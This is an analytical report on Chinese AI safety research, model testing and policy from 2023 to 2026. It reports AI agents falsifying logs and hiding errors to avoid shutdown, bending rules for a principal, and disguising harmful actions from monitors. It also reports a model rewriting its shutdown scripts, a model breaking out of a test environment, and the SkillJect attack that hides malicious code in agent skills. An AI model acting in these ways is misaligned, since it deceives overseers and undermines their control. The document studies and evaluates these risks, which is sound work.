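To train the editor, the team assembled about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a correction. Human annotators and two language models, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, wrote the corrections according to set principles and left good answers unchanged. The team first trained the editor to copy answers, then to correct them. Ji and colleagues argue that a small model can do this because editing an answer is easier than writing one from scratch.

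They tested editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 11 chatbots. The 7-billion version produced these changes, compared with the chatbots' original answers:

| Original chatbot | Empathy | Reasoning | Helpfulness on risky questions | Harmlessness on risky questions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +6.2% | +17.5% | +26.9% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +10.4% | +63.9% | +36.2% | +2.0% |
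| Alpaca-7B | +99.4% | +78.7% | +36.6% | +58.9% | +11.8% |
| Beaver-7B (trained with Safe RLHF) | +98.3% | +83.5% | +15.4% | +9.0% | +10.3% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +95.0% | +70.1% | −0.7% | +3.3% | +9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | +82.5% | +55.2% | +21.9% | +23.8% | +4.0% |

The two columns on risky questions average the results from two question sets. They also explain why the paper gives the average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in its abstract but 21.9% in its results. The 68.9% is the average for empathy and reasoning, and the 21.9% is for helpfulness on risky questions. The smaller figure is more relevant to safety because it covers the questions on which a chatbot is most likely to refuse or do harm.

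The editor helped most when the original chatbot had little safety training. It made almost no difference to the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. A simpler method, having GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers, raised helpfulness by 26.6%, more than the editor did, but raised harmlessness by only 15.3%.

#### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

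If AI systems become more capable than people, the people supervising them will have to check work they could not have produced themselves. A 7-billion-parameter model that improves GPT-4's answers looks like a small example of a weaker supervisor succeeding, and Ji and colleagues present it as one.

The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. The editor was small, but GPT-4 and another large model wrote many of the corrections it was trained on, and those models were as capable as the one it was correcting. An editor may also improve tone, add a warning or remove an insult without understanding the subject. The experiments did not test harder tasks, such as finding a subtle error in a long proof or a hidden flaw in software.

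The team calculates that aligning a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with RLHF would take 22.5 times the training resources of the 7-billion-parameter editor. But the editor adds computing time to every answer, which RLHF does not, so a service with many users could lose the saving.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) edits the answer as the chatbot writes it. The chatbot writes one sentence, the editor copies or rewrites it, and the chatbot continues from the edited text. This makes an early mistake less likely to affect the rest of the answer. The method could be useful for long reasoning, but agents need a check before they act, because rewriting a sentence can't undo a sent email or a deleted file.

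### Looking inside models

*Aligner* would probably count as an alignment paper in a tally by research direction, but it also contains an interpretability experiment. Ji and colleagues found a pattern in the editor's internal activity that corresponded to how heavily it rewrote an answer. When they strengthened or weakened the pattern, the amount of rewriting changed almost in proportion (R² of about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit).

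The *Aligner* team changed the pattern and saw the output change, which is stronger evidence that the pattern affects the model's answers than being able to read it. Another Peking University group had found that a simple linear method could recover, from a language model's internal activity, what different characters believed. That result shows that the information is present, but the model could still answer without using it. However, the *Aligner* team's pattern concerned a harmless editing habit in a small model. Finding a pattern for deception in a frontier model would be much harder, since researchers may not be able to get clear examples of deception from the model.

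Ma Yi of the University of Hong Kong is instead trying to design a language model architecture in which every step has a mathematical explanation. If it worked at scale, engineers would not have to reconstruct a model's reasoning afterwards. But developers have little reason to adopt a new design unless it performs as well as current ones.

More Chinese work on large models' internal mechanisms appeared in the spring of 2026. AI Safety in China lists a Shanghai AI Laboratory paper on the mechanisms behind "moral indifference" in language models, and one led by Peking University on finding and reactivating hidden safety mechanisms after further training. Reactivating these mechanisms matters for open-weight models because users can weaken their safeguards by retraining them. Two papers from January, both involving Zhejiang University, deal with preserving or repairing safety after such retraining.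 Interpretability research is no longer confined to small models and theory, though a few titles do not show that it has caught up with the other research directions.

### Agents that put the task first

An AI agent can do harm even when each sentence it writes looks acceptable. In 2026, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile studied this by giving ten frontier models tasks that the models could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to AI Safety in China.

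Agents were especially likely to show the behaviour in two situations. When they had signs that someone might shut them down, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. When they worked for a particular person or group, they bent rules to serve that party at others' expense. Better reasoning did not lower the overall rate, but models that reasoned better shifted from deception towards breaking the rules openly and justifying it.

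The 65% figure measures agents' behavior when they must choose between finishing the task and following the rules. In ordinary use, a safe way to finish the task usually exists, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave there. Still, a well-behaved agent forced to choose should leave the task unfinished, and most of these agents broke the rules instead.

A Fudan University team led by Yang Min reached a related result with AutoControl Arena, a system for building artificial test environments. Files, databases and tools run as real code so they behave consistently, while a language model generates the surrounding dialogue. Weaker agents in these environments did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. If this pattern holds more widely, monitors that look for obvious errors will become less useful as agents improve.

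#### Guards and repairs

Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork projects put its director's 45-degree rule into practice in 2025. The lab has also worked on monitors that explain why an agent's actions are unsafe. Its AgentDoG reads the record of what an agent did and identifies the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the harm that could result. If an AI agent that books travel leaked a customer's card number, AgentDoG might trace the leak to hidden instructions on a hotel's web page. An engineer could then block that route, which would not be possible with only a warning of "unsafe".

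The laboratory released AgentDoG in three sizes, from 4 to 8 billion parameters, with a test set of 500 agent records that people had checked. It reported that AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, general models that were among the best available at the time. A specialised model may well beat a general one at a narrow task, but the laboratory built both the monitor and the test, and 500 records cannot represent every way agents with many tools may fail.

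Tianjin University's AIR is designed to handle failures that preventive safeguards miss. It detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers report success rates above 90% for detection, repair and removal of the cause. If each step worked in exactly 90% of cases, independently of the others, all three would work in about 73% (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). AIR also relies on the agent to help repair the damage, which is reasonable after an accident but less so if the agent is hiding what it did.

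Researchers studying coding agents hid malicious code in "skills", packages that give an agent extra abilities, and wrote documentation with innocent-looking instructions to run it. The attack, SkillJect, succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for simply inserting a malicious instruction. The researchers recommend checking whether a package's code matches its documentation, because a filter that checks only the instructions misses the attack.

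### Gaming the training score

CMLKevin and Sun hope that auditing practice tasks will catch reward hacking, which is cheating to earn training rewards. For example, a coding agent could change the tests it must pass instead of fixing the program.

The Peking University methods already had a version of this problem, because a chatbot trained against an imperfect cost model can learn to produce answers that the model wrongly scores as safe. Ji and colleagues describe how the error can build up over repeated rounds of RLHF, because the reward model has learned from answers that no longer resemble the chatbot's own. The chatbot may then learn, for instance, to write longer answers whether or not they are safe.

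To fix this, the researchers had the editor correct the chatbot's latest answers, then used each before-and-after pair as new training data. Over three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model became both safer and more helpful. Ordinary repeated training made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. The experiment supports using fresh data from the current model, though it covered only chat answers, not agents that can tamper with their tests.

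DeepSeek, one of China's leading model developers, has developed methods for reducing reward hacking in agents, which AI Safety in China covered in October 2026. Developers are well placed to do this work because they control the training tasks and can see in detail how a model earned its score, while university teams usually receive only the finished model. They also have a commercial reason to do it, since an agent that fakes passing tests is a bad product, though this incentive is weaker for dangers that customers would not notice.

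### State goals and international research

Chinese safety research has followed international research more closely than government plans in its choice of problems and methods. Dai and colleagues combined RLHF, which researchers abroad had developed, with established mathematics for learning under constraints, and built on an American model and dataset. *Aligner* uses the goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that Anthropic's researchers had popularised, and compares its method with one from Anthropic. Chinese scientists also help set the international research agenda. Zhou Bowen, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's report (2026) in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

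The order of events supports the same conclusion. Safe RLHF appeared in October 2023, three months before NSFC first offered grants for value alignment, and AI Safety in China reported three broad Chinese surveys of alignment that autumn. By the spring of 2024, Tianjin University researchers were testing language models for power-seeking, and Peking University had published its attacks on agents. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark only in 2026, the same year TC260 gave agents their own category. Government money may have allowed these subjects to grow, but researchers had already chosen them.

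State priorities are easier to find in the definition of harm. Safe RLHF works the same way whatever annotators label as unsafe. A company could replace Peking University's 14 categories with TC260's 31 risks, and the same method would train a chatbot to avoid political offences as well as violence. Methods for reducing harmful answers are therefore useful to companies that must pass a content test, whatever their inventors intended. Shanghai AI Laboratory linked harm to state priorities more openly in FLAMES, a test that covers both standard principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

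Researchers can also respond quickly to security alarms. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry, the national emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings or guidance. Concordia AI's list of research on OpenClaw includes a security framework from Tsinghua and Ant Group, an auditing tool from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, and a software flaw that CAICT and two universities had disclosed and patched. Officials and researchers were reacting to the same product, so the timing does not prove that the warnings caused the research. But the research addressed data leaks and malicious plug-ins, and officials could use it immediately.

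Shanghai AI Laboratory has the closest ties to both policy and research. In 2024, IAPS described it as a government-backed institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry and doesn't include safety in its stated focus. Its director now chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, and its researchers publish in English on questions that foreign laboratories also study.

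## Testing Chinese models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Safety tests of AI models measure either ability, such as whether a model can find a way into a protected computer, or safeguards, such as whether it refuses to help someone break in. Testers need both results because a weak model without safeguards may be harmless, while a capable one becomes dangerous once someone gets past its refusals. The tests that companies must run to register a chatbot cover safeguards, mainly against banned content. Starting in 2024, Chinese institutes also tested for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

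### The first benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) sorted about 30,000 questions into 66 categories of harm, and included ways to test both attacks on a model's safeguards and defences against those attacks. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES, it evaluated chatbots' written answers.

AIIA and CAICT started their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, the first round included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", so a Chinese test covered some loss-of-control concerns five months before TC260 published its Framework. The early 2025 update covered only hallucinations, or invented facts. Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He withdrew that judgement in a later issue after finding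 that CAICT had also been testing models that write software.

In November 2025 CAICT compared Chinese tests with foreign ones. According to Concordia AI's summary, foreign testers emphasised frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers looked more at whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own report fits that description, since it did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested for most frontier risks four months earlier. In February 2026 *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues) added a frontier-risk benchmark from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing.

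### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025), a guide for developers that is separate from TC260's Framework. In the guide, "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. Assessors define each scenario by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need.

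These lines divide models into three zones. Developers may release a green model for routine use if they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Developers should suspend development or release of a red model until the risk has come down.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the companion test report, reports tests of 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek.

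| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research outside human control | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

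No model was rated red. The entry for biology and chemistry reflects uncertainty, because the researchers wanted more detailed threat scenarios before drawing a firmer conclusion. They also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models, the opposite of what the laboratory's 45-degree rule calls for.

#### One model, step by step

The cyberattack tests of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight reasoning model, are an example of the method. In the scenario, a person with some technical knowledge uses the model to attack known weaknesses, and the setting is a virtual computer with security tools and internet access. To measure ability, the laboratory used 40 professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. It also tested whether models could carry out an attack on their own.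 No model crossed the yellow line, so R1 was rated green for this risk.

The laboratory also scores general ability, so that it can compare a model's risk with how capable the model is. It first puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1:

(model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 69.7%, the weakest model 25.2% and the strongest 77.8%. R1's result is therefore

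(69.7 − 25.2) / (77.8 − 25.2) ≈ 0.85.

R1 averages about 0.89 on the 11 general benchmarks for which the laboratory lists scores. Its capability score gives equal weight to this average and to benchmarks specific to the risk, such as questions about cybersecurity.

This score only ranks R1 against the other 17 models. If the test had included a stronger model, R1's score would have been lower, even though R1 itself was the same. The score can help identify which models to examine more closely, but the zones have to be based on the threat scenarios.

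R1 also shows a gap in the prescribed responses, because a yellow rating would have called for DeepSeek to control the release of a model that anyone could already download.

#### Later versions

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. The new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds more complex cyberattack scenarios, measures how well models persuade other models, examines agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests countermeasures. It covers five risk areas and omits biology and chemistry, where the 2025 result was least certain. The laboratory describes the edition on its project site, AI45Lab, as an incremental update, so it may not have dropped the subject.

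In November 2026, Concordia AI returned to the problem of open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The paper uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the 2025 framework and examines which of that framework's measures still work after a model is released. Many do not, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse, block a customer or return to an earlier version. Users may also weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain the model on harmless data.

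Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set more cautious limits in their tests before release. They also add society's resilience to the harm as a fourth element of the threat scenarios. They note that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Their risk list leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is the weakest part of the argument. A developer's inability to observe or recall copies of a model is as much of a problem when the model itself misbehaves as when a criminal misuses it. Z.AI also has an interest in this conclusion, since it releases open-weight models.

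### CAICT's tests of coding models

In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It published the full results in November. ChinAI and Concordia AI report the two releases separately, but the companies, the number of models and the ratings are the same, so both releases almost certainly describe the same test.

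The testers looked for ordinary faults, such as code that doesn't work, and for willingness to help with attacks. Concordia AI gives these results:

- When people without expertise described an attack in words, the models produced working code in 32.7% of attempts. Of the outputs, 9.5% could have done real harm without any changes.
- When testers used more advanced methods to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
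- When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.
- When the task was to explain existing code, the models made mistakes, but CAICT thought the potential for misuse was lower.

These results are compatible with Shanghai AI Laboratory's green rating for cyberattacks, published the same month and covering two of the same three companies, because the tests measured different things. CAICT found that the models would often write harmful code, whereas the laboratory found that they could not yet carry out attacks serious enough to cross its yellow line. PACEbench, a later benchmark from the laboratory and two partners, supports both findings. Seven frontier models completed some of its simple exercises but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences. A company that read only the laboratory's rating could have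 concluded in 2025 that its safeguards were good enough, but the low refusal rates in CAICT's test would become a serious problem once the models' abilities improved.

Most of CAICT's results don't name the model tested. For example, it reported that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" tripled under attack. Without a name, other researchers can't repeat the test or check whether the company's next version is better. One exception, a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, named DeepSeek's R1. Sensitive categories came up in 6% of its written reasoning, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Although the report has a section on frontier risks, CAICT was still looking for banned content, now in the model's reasoning too.

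#### The 2026 round

CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. ChinAI highlights tests of coding models, model development platforms and AI smartphones. Other tests in the round measure how well agents automate security work and how much programming AI does by itself. These are tests of usefulness, and they belong in a safety programme only because *anquan* also covers computer security.

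In November CAICT published results on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the facts. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time. The average is misleading because only one model was between 5% and 10%, while fourteen were above that range and eleven were below it. The published summary does not list which models are in each group.

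### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform's first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. Each model gets a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index meant to reflect both, so a model can have a low index because it can do little or because its safeguards are good.

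The platform also picks out the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety, which are those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, model B scores 60 and 40, and model C scores 55 and 70. A and B belong to this group because A is the most capable and B is the least safe. C does not, because B is more capable and less safe. In 2025 most models in this group were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but were about as safe.

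Over the year to that report, the highest Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, which can never fall, so it reflects the worst model so far rather than the typical one. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control.

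Models from many countries did poorly on tests of their safeguards. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four fifths of the questions, and 35% refused less than one fifth. Concordia AI treated dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

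In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety scores for loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous questions but have no equally reliable method for making it honest. Customers are also less likely to notice when a model is dishonest.

The newsletter then reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, a much sharper rise than any in the 2025 report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, at the World AI Conference. New models probably account for much of the rise, since abilities were growing fast, but a new version can also change the tests or how their results are combined. Comparing old and new models on the same version would separate these effects.

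### A named test of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is unusual because the developer paid for it and the results identify the model by name. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no right to change or veto the findings. The testers had only ordinary customer access through an API. They compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

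The findings on ability were fairly reassuring. The model trailed the best closed and open models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It did better than people on some biology benchmarks and might make certain laboratory problems easier for someone without the usual knowledge.

The safeguards were weaker. When testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, so in the area where they helped least, they made up for less than half of the loss. In another test, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

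TC260 described the same behaviour in version 3.0 of its Framework but did not name models or give rates. Concordia AI gave both but advised caution, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that does so may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the rate too low, or it may play along with a scenario it treats as fiction, which would make the rate too high.

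The 12% figure is more relevant to customers who use the model through a service with guardrails, and the higher figure to people who download it, since they don't have to add any.

Other Chinese testers have found that safeguards fail much more often when harmful requests are disguised. China Science Daily's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026) describes how a data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics tested 38 models on 313 high-risk science questions. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, while disguised ones succeeded between 26.5% and 53.8% of the time, depending on the method. The registration tests do not require companies to try disguised requests, so they may underestimate how often safeguards fail. The testers also found that 55.1% of the answers the models gave were both fairly reliable and open to serious misuse, so making a model more accurate can make its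 failures to refuse more dangerous.

### A state benchmark with familiar contents

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks and to include attempts to get past safeguards, which would improve on the registration tests.

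The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's list for registering chatbots also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre has probably adopted that list. If so, the state's newest benchmark will test more rigorously for familiar harms, while testing for weapons and self-replication risks will still be left to institutes that run voluntary tests.

### How outside testers see Chinese models

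Foreign governments test Chinese models too, mostly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American study of a Moonshot AI model. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Two weeks later, a US security company said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). American models had done similar things.

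The gap in ability did not last long. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AISI, finds that Moonshot's next model matched a June 2026 model from Anthropic on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November. AISI had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The green ratings of July 2025 therefore do not show how current models would rate.

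Outside reviewers are more critical of what companies disclose. China Economic Review cites a count of 857 Chinese releases, of which only nine had safety results published by the day of launch. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers from several countries, credits Z.AI with sharing more about how it assesses risk, though its reviewers still found such disclosures inadequate. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company in any country got more than a C- for its preparations against existential risks, and the reviewers criticised leading American developers for weakening earlier promises to pause.

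### Who can act on a bad result

A red rating from Shanghai AI Laboratory is supposed to lead to a suspension, but the developer decides whether it does. CAICT can refuse a certificate, and the company may lose some customers as a result. The CAC can hold up registration, but its procedure includes none of these tests. In an interview that ChinAI quotes, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

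Some developers seem to respond to risk. In autumn 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Kimi's developer had taken steps to curb cyberattacks. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek probably came too late for that. If the "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, the results appeared more than three months after that version was finished. DeepSeek can use them to improve its next model, and businesses can use them to decide which guardrails to add, but they cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

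## The leadership's agenda and the 15th Five-Year Plan, 2025 to 2026

Whether the CAC ever holds back a model because of a dangerous ability depends partly on what the Party's leaders ask of it. In 2024 they said little to domestic audiences about frontier AI risks. From April 2025 they addressed AI safety again in a Politburo study session, a State Council policy, a five-year plan and a speech by Xi Jinping. In autumn 2026 the minister of state security and the Party's theory journal published essays on the subject. These texts differ greatly in authority, and the most alarming sentence is in one that is not binding.

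### From a study session to government policy

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert briefs the Party's top officials, and then Xi speaks. The expert was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and the second scientist to lead a session on AI, after Gao Wen in 2018. Study sessions do not create rules, but officials reuse Xi's wording when they draft binding documents.

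Xi called the risks of AI unprecedented. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, his remarks closely match the plan's later call for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Chen and Gu (2026) point out in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that the State Council had already used nearly the same wording in its "AI+" opinions of August 2025. It took four months for Xi's remarks to become an official task.

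The formula describes several jobs. To stop an AI agent from copying itself between rented cloud servers, for example, someone has to collect the records that show the copying, decide beforehand how much is alarming, and have the authority to order the cloud companies to shut the servers down. The approach suits dangers that give signs before they do serious harm, as epidemics and floods often do. It is a weaker defence against a model that conceals its actions, because the people monitoring it would have little to report.

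The "AI+" policy is mainly about deployment, where officials can point to results. Chen and Gu, who write for the state newspaper *Global Times*, report that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI and that generative AI has more than 600 million users. They put the core industries of the "intelligent economy" at over 1 trillion yuan. If that category matches the core AI sector in the State Council's 2017 plan, China reached its 2030 target about four years early. Progress on monitoring and early warning is much harder to judge because those tasks have no comparable measure.

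### The 14th and 15th plans compared

The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan sets out the state's "strategic intentions" and the government's work priorities, and provides "guidance and regulation" for the rest of society. It carries more weight across the government than the "AI+" opinions, but it is not a law that a company can break.

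| Subject | 14th plan, 2021 to 2025 | 15th plan, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a task | One clause on safety technology, among cybersecurity measures | Provisions in several sections |
| Risk management | Nothing specific to AI | Management of AI risks over the full life cycle |
| Monitoring and early warning | For cyberattacks | For AI safety risks |
| Emergency response | Nothing specific to AI | Part of the framework for AI risks |
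| Registration and assessment | No registration of algorithms | Stronger algorithm registration and security assessments |
| Law and ethics | Rules for driverless cars and other new services; science ethics in general | Better laws and ethics guidelines for AI |
| Employment | Not linked to AI | Monitoring of AI's effects on jobs, retraining, help for workers |
| Examples of AI risks | None | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |

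Life-cycle risk management could be the most important addition. A model's life cycle begins with the choice of training data, long before the launch that would bring the model into the CAC's registry, and includes the months in which engineers test the finished model internally. If ministries took the phrase literally, they would need a way to learn about models during those months. They could also treat it as a label for the checks they already make. TC260 had arranged its Framework by life-cycle stage since 2025, so officials at least had guidance to draw on.

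Registration and security assessment had been in force for about four years by then, so the plan gave them political support but created no new duty. The CAC can cite the plan when it asks for staff or tries to extend the registry.

Job losses get more attention than any other harm. The planners want officials to monitor the labour market, support companies that keep workers, and help people who lose their jobs find new ones. They are also counting on AI to create jobs. A separate policy document on AI and employment was in preparation in early 2026. Large-scale unemployment would worry any government concerned with social stability, though most engineers would not call job losses a safety problem.

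#### Counting the mentions

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th plan and six in the 14th. Concordia AI counts 30 in the 15th. Neither explains its method, but the difference probably comes from how they counted repeated uses in one passage and compound terms such as "AI+".

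AI has become far more prominent on either count, but that doesn't show that safety has gained priority relative to development. One of the six mentions in 2021 was about safety. Safety would need about nine of the 52 new mentions to keep the same share, and nobody has published a count of the safety mentions. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes AI in the new plan as the organising logic for transforming industry. The planners want shared computing clusters, national datasets and coordinated development of models, chips and cloud services. Economic planning minister Zheng Shanjie said that one projection behind the plan's AI targets was for AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030. Concordia AI's review of the plan's safety provisions mentions no figure.

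### Which risks the plan names

Concordia AI found only three concrete risks in the plan: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Chinese rules had dealt with all three by 2023. The plan does not name AI help with biological or chemical weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks, deception by models or loss of control, although TC260 had already covered most of these in two versions of its Framework.

Concordia AI considers the general wording about risks sensible for a document that has to stay relevant for five years. A list of dangers drawn up in 2021 would probably have omitted agents that edit their own shutdown scripts. But the planners were specific about technology, naming multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, swarm intelligence and more efficient ways of training and running models. These details will date at least as quickly as a reference to biological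 weapons. The planners also called for "exploring pathways" towards general AI, a cautious phrase for a goal whose dangers Chinese scientists had been describing since 2021. It seems more likely that the drafters had decided which technologies they wanted, while ministries had not yet agreed on which frontier risks to include in a national plan.

The plan also supports a way of regulating that suits familiar risks better than extreme ones. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to "trigger-based regulation" in the chapter on emerging industries, which include AI-driven robots. Under this approach, regulators let companies go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. China treated generative AI similarly at first, and the approach has worked well enough for problems such as misleading videos, which officials can order platforms to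 remove. But if a model helped someone make a pathogen, the trigger might be an outbreak. Trigger-based regulation could work for such dangers only if regulators acted on a warning sign, such as a failed laboratory test, rather than on the harm itself.

Other statements from the March meetings were slightly more definite. The NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, after a vaguer line about safety and ethics the year before. Industry minister Li Lecheng told reporters that AI must remain under people's control. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Qi's company sells cyber defence and delegates' proposals are not binding, but he gave the warning as a participant in the official meetings.

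### Did safety enter a plan only in 2026?

The 2021 plan already had a clause on AI safety technology, so the claim is false as worded. There is better support for the narrower claim that the 2026 plan was the first five-year plan to include instructions for officials on managing the risks of AI systems.

Even the narrower version needs qualifying, because the 2021 plan's provisions on driverless vehicles dealt with a similar problem under another heading. Most of the 2026 content had also appeared elsewhere first. In March 2026 it entered a higher-ranking document that a wider range of officials had to take notice of.

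AI safety had also become less a branch of cybersecurity. Mei Danowski, co-founder of the research firm Natto Thoughts, finds that the new plan's main cybersecurity section is in the part on national security and covers infrastructure, backup systems and cloud services. The AI provisions are spread across the plan.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. China's premier had opened the conference in 2024 and 2025. Xi made four recommendations, on open innovation, safety, exchange between cultures and global governance. On safety, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay safe and controllable. According to The Straits Times, he also asked for close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks" and said that it should "always remain under human control".

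The speech has no legal force, but officials and Party writers have to follow its line. The phrase about human control had already appeared in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The pairing of intrinsic and derivative risks is closer to TC260's risk categories. Xi may have been using the terms loosely, but technical committees and leaders were now describing the problem in similar language. Distinguishing flaws in the model from effects on society is more useful to a regulator than a general promise of control, because different people have to deal with each.

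The audience was partly foreign, and safety was one recommendation of four. The strongest domestic evidence is still the Politburo session and the plan.

### State security and the call to slow down

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in a government outlet on 13 September 2026. According to The Straits Times, Chen wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in every respect. Chen runs the civilian intelligence service and can direct its work, but the essay is not an order to other ministries.

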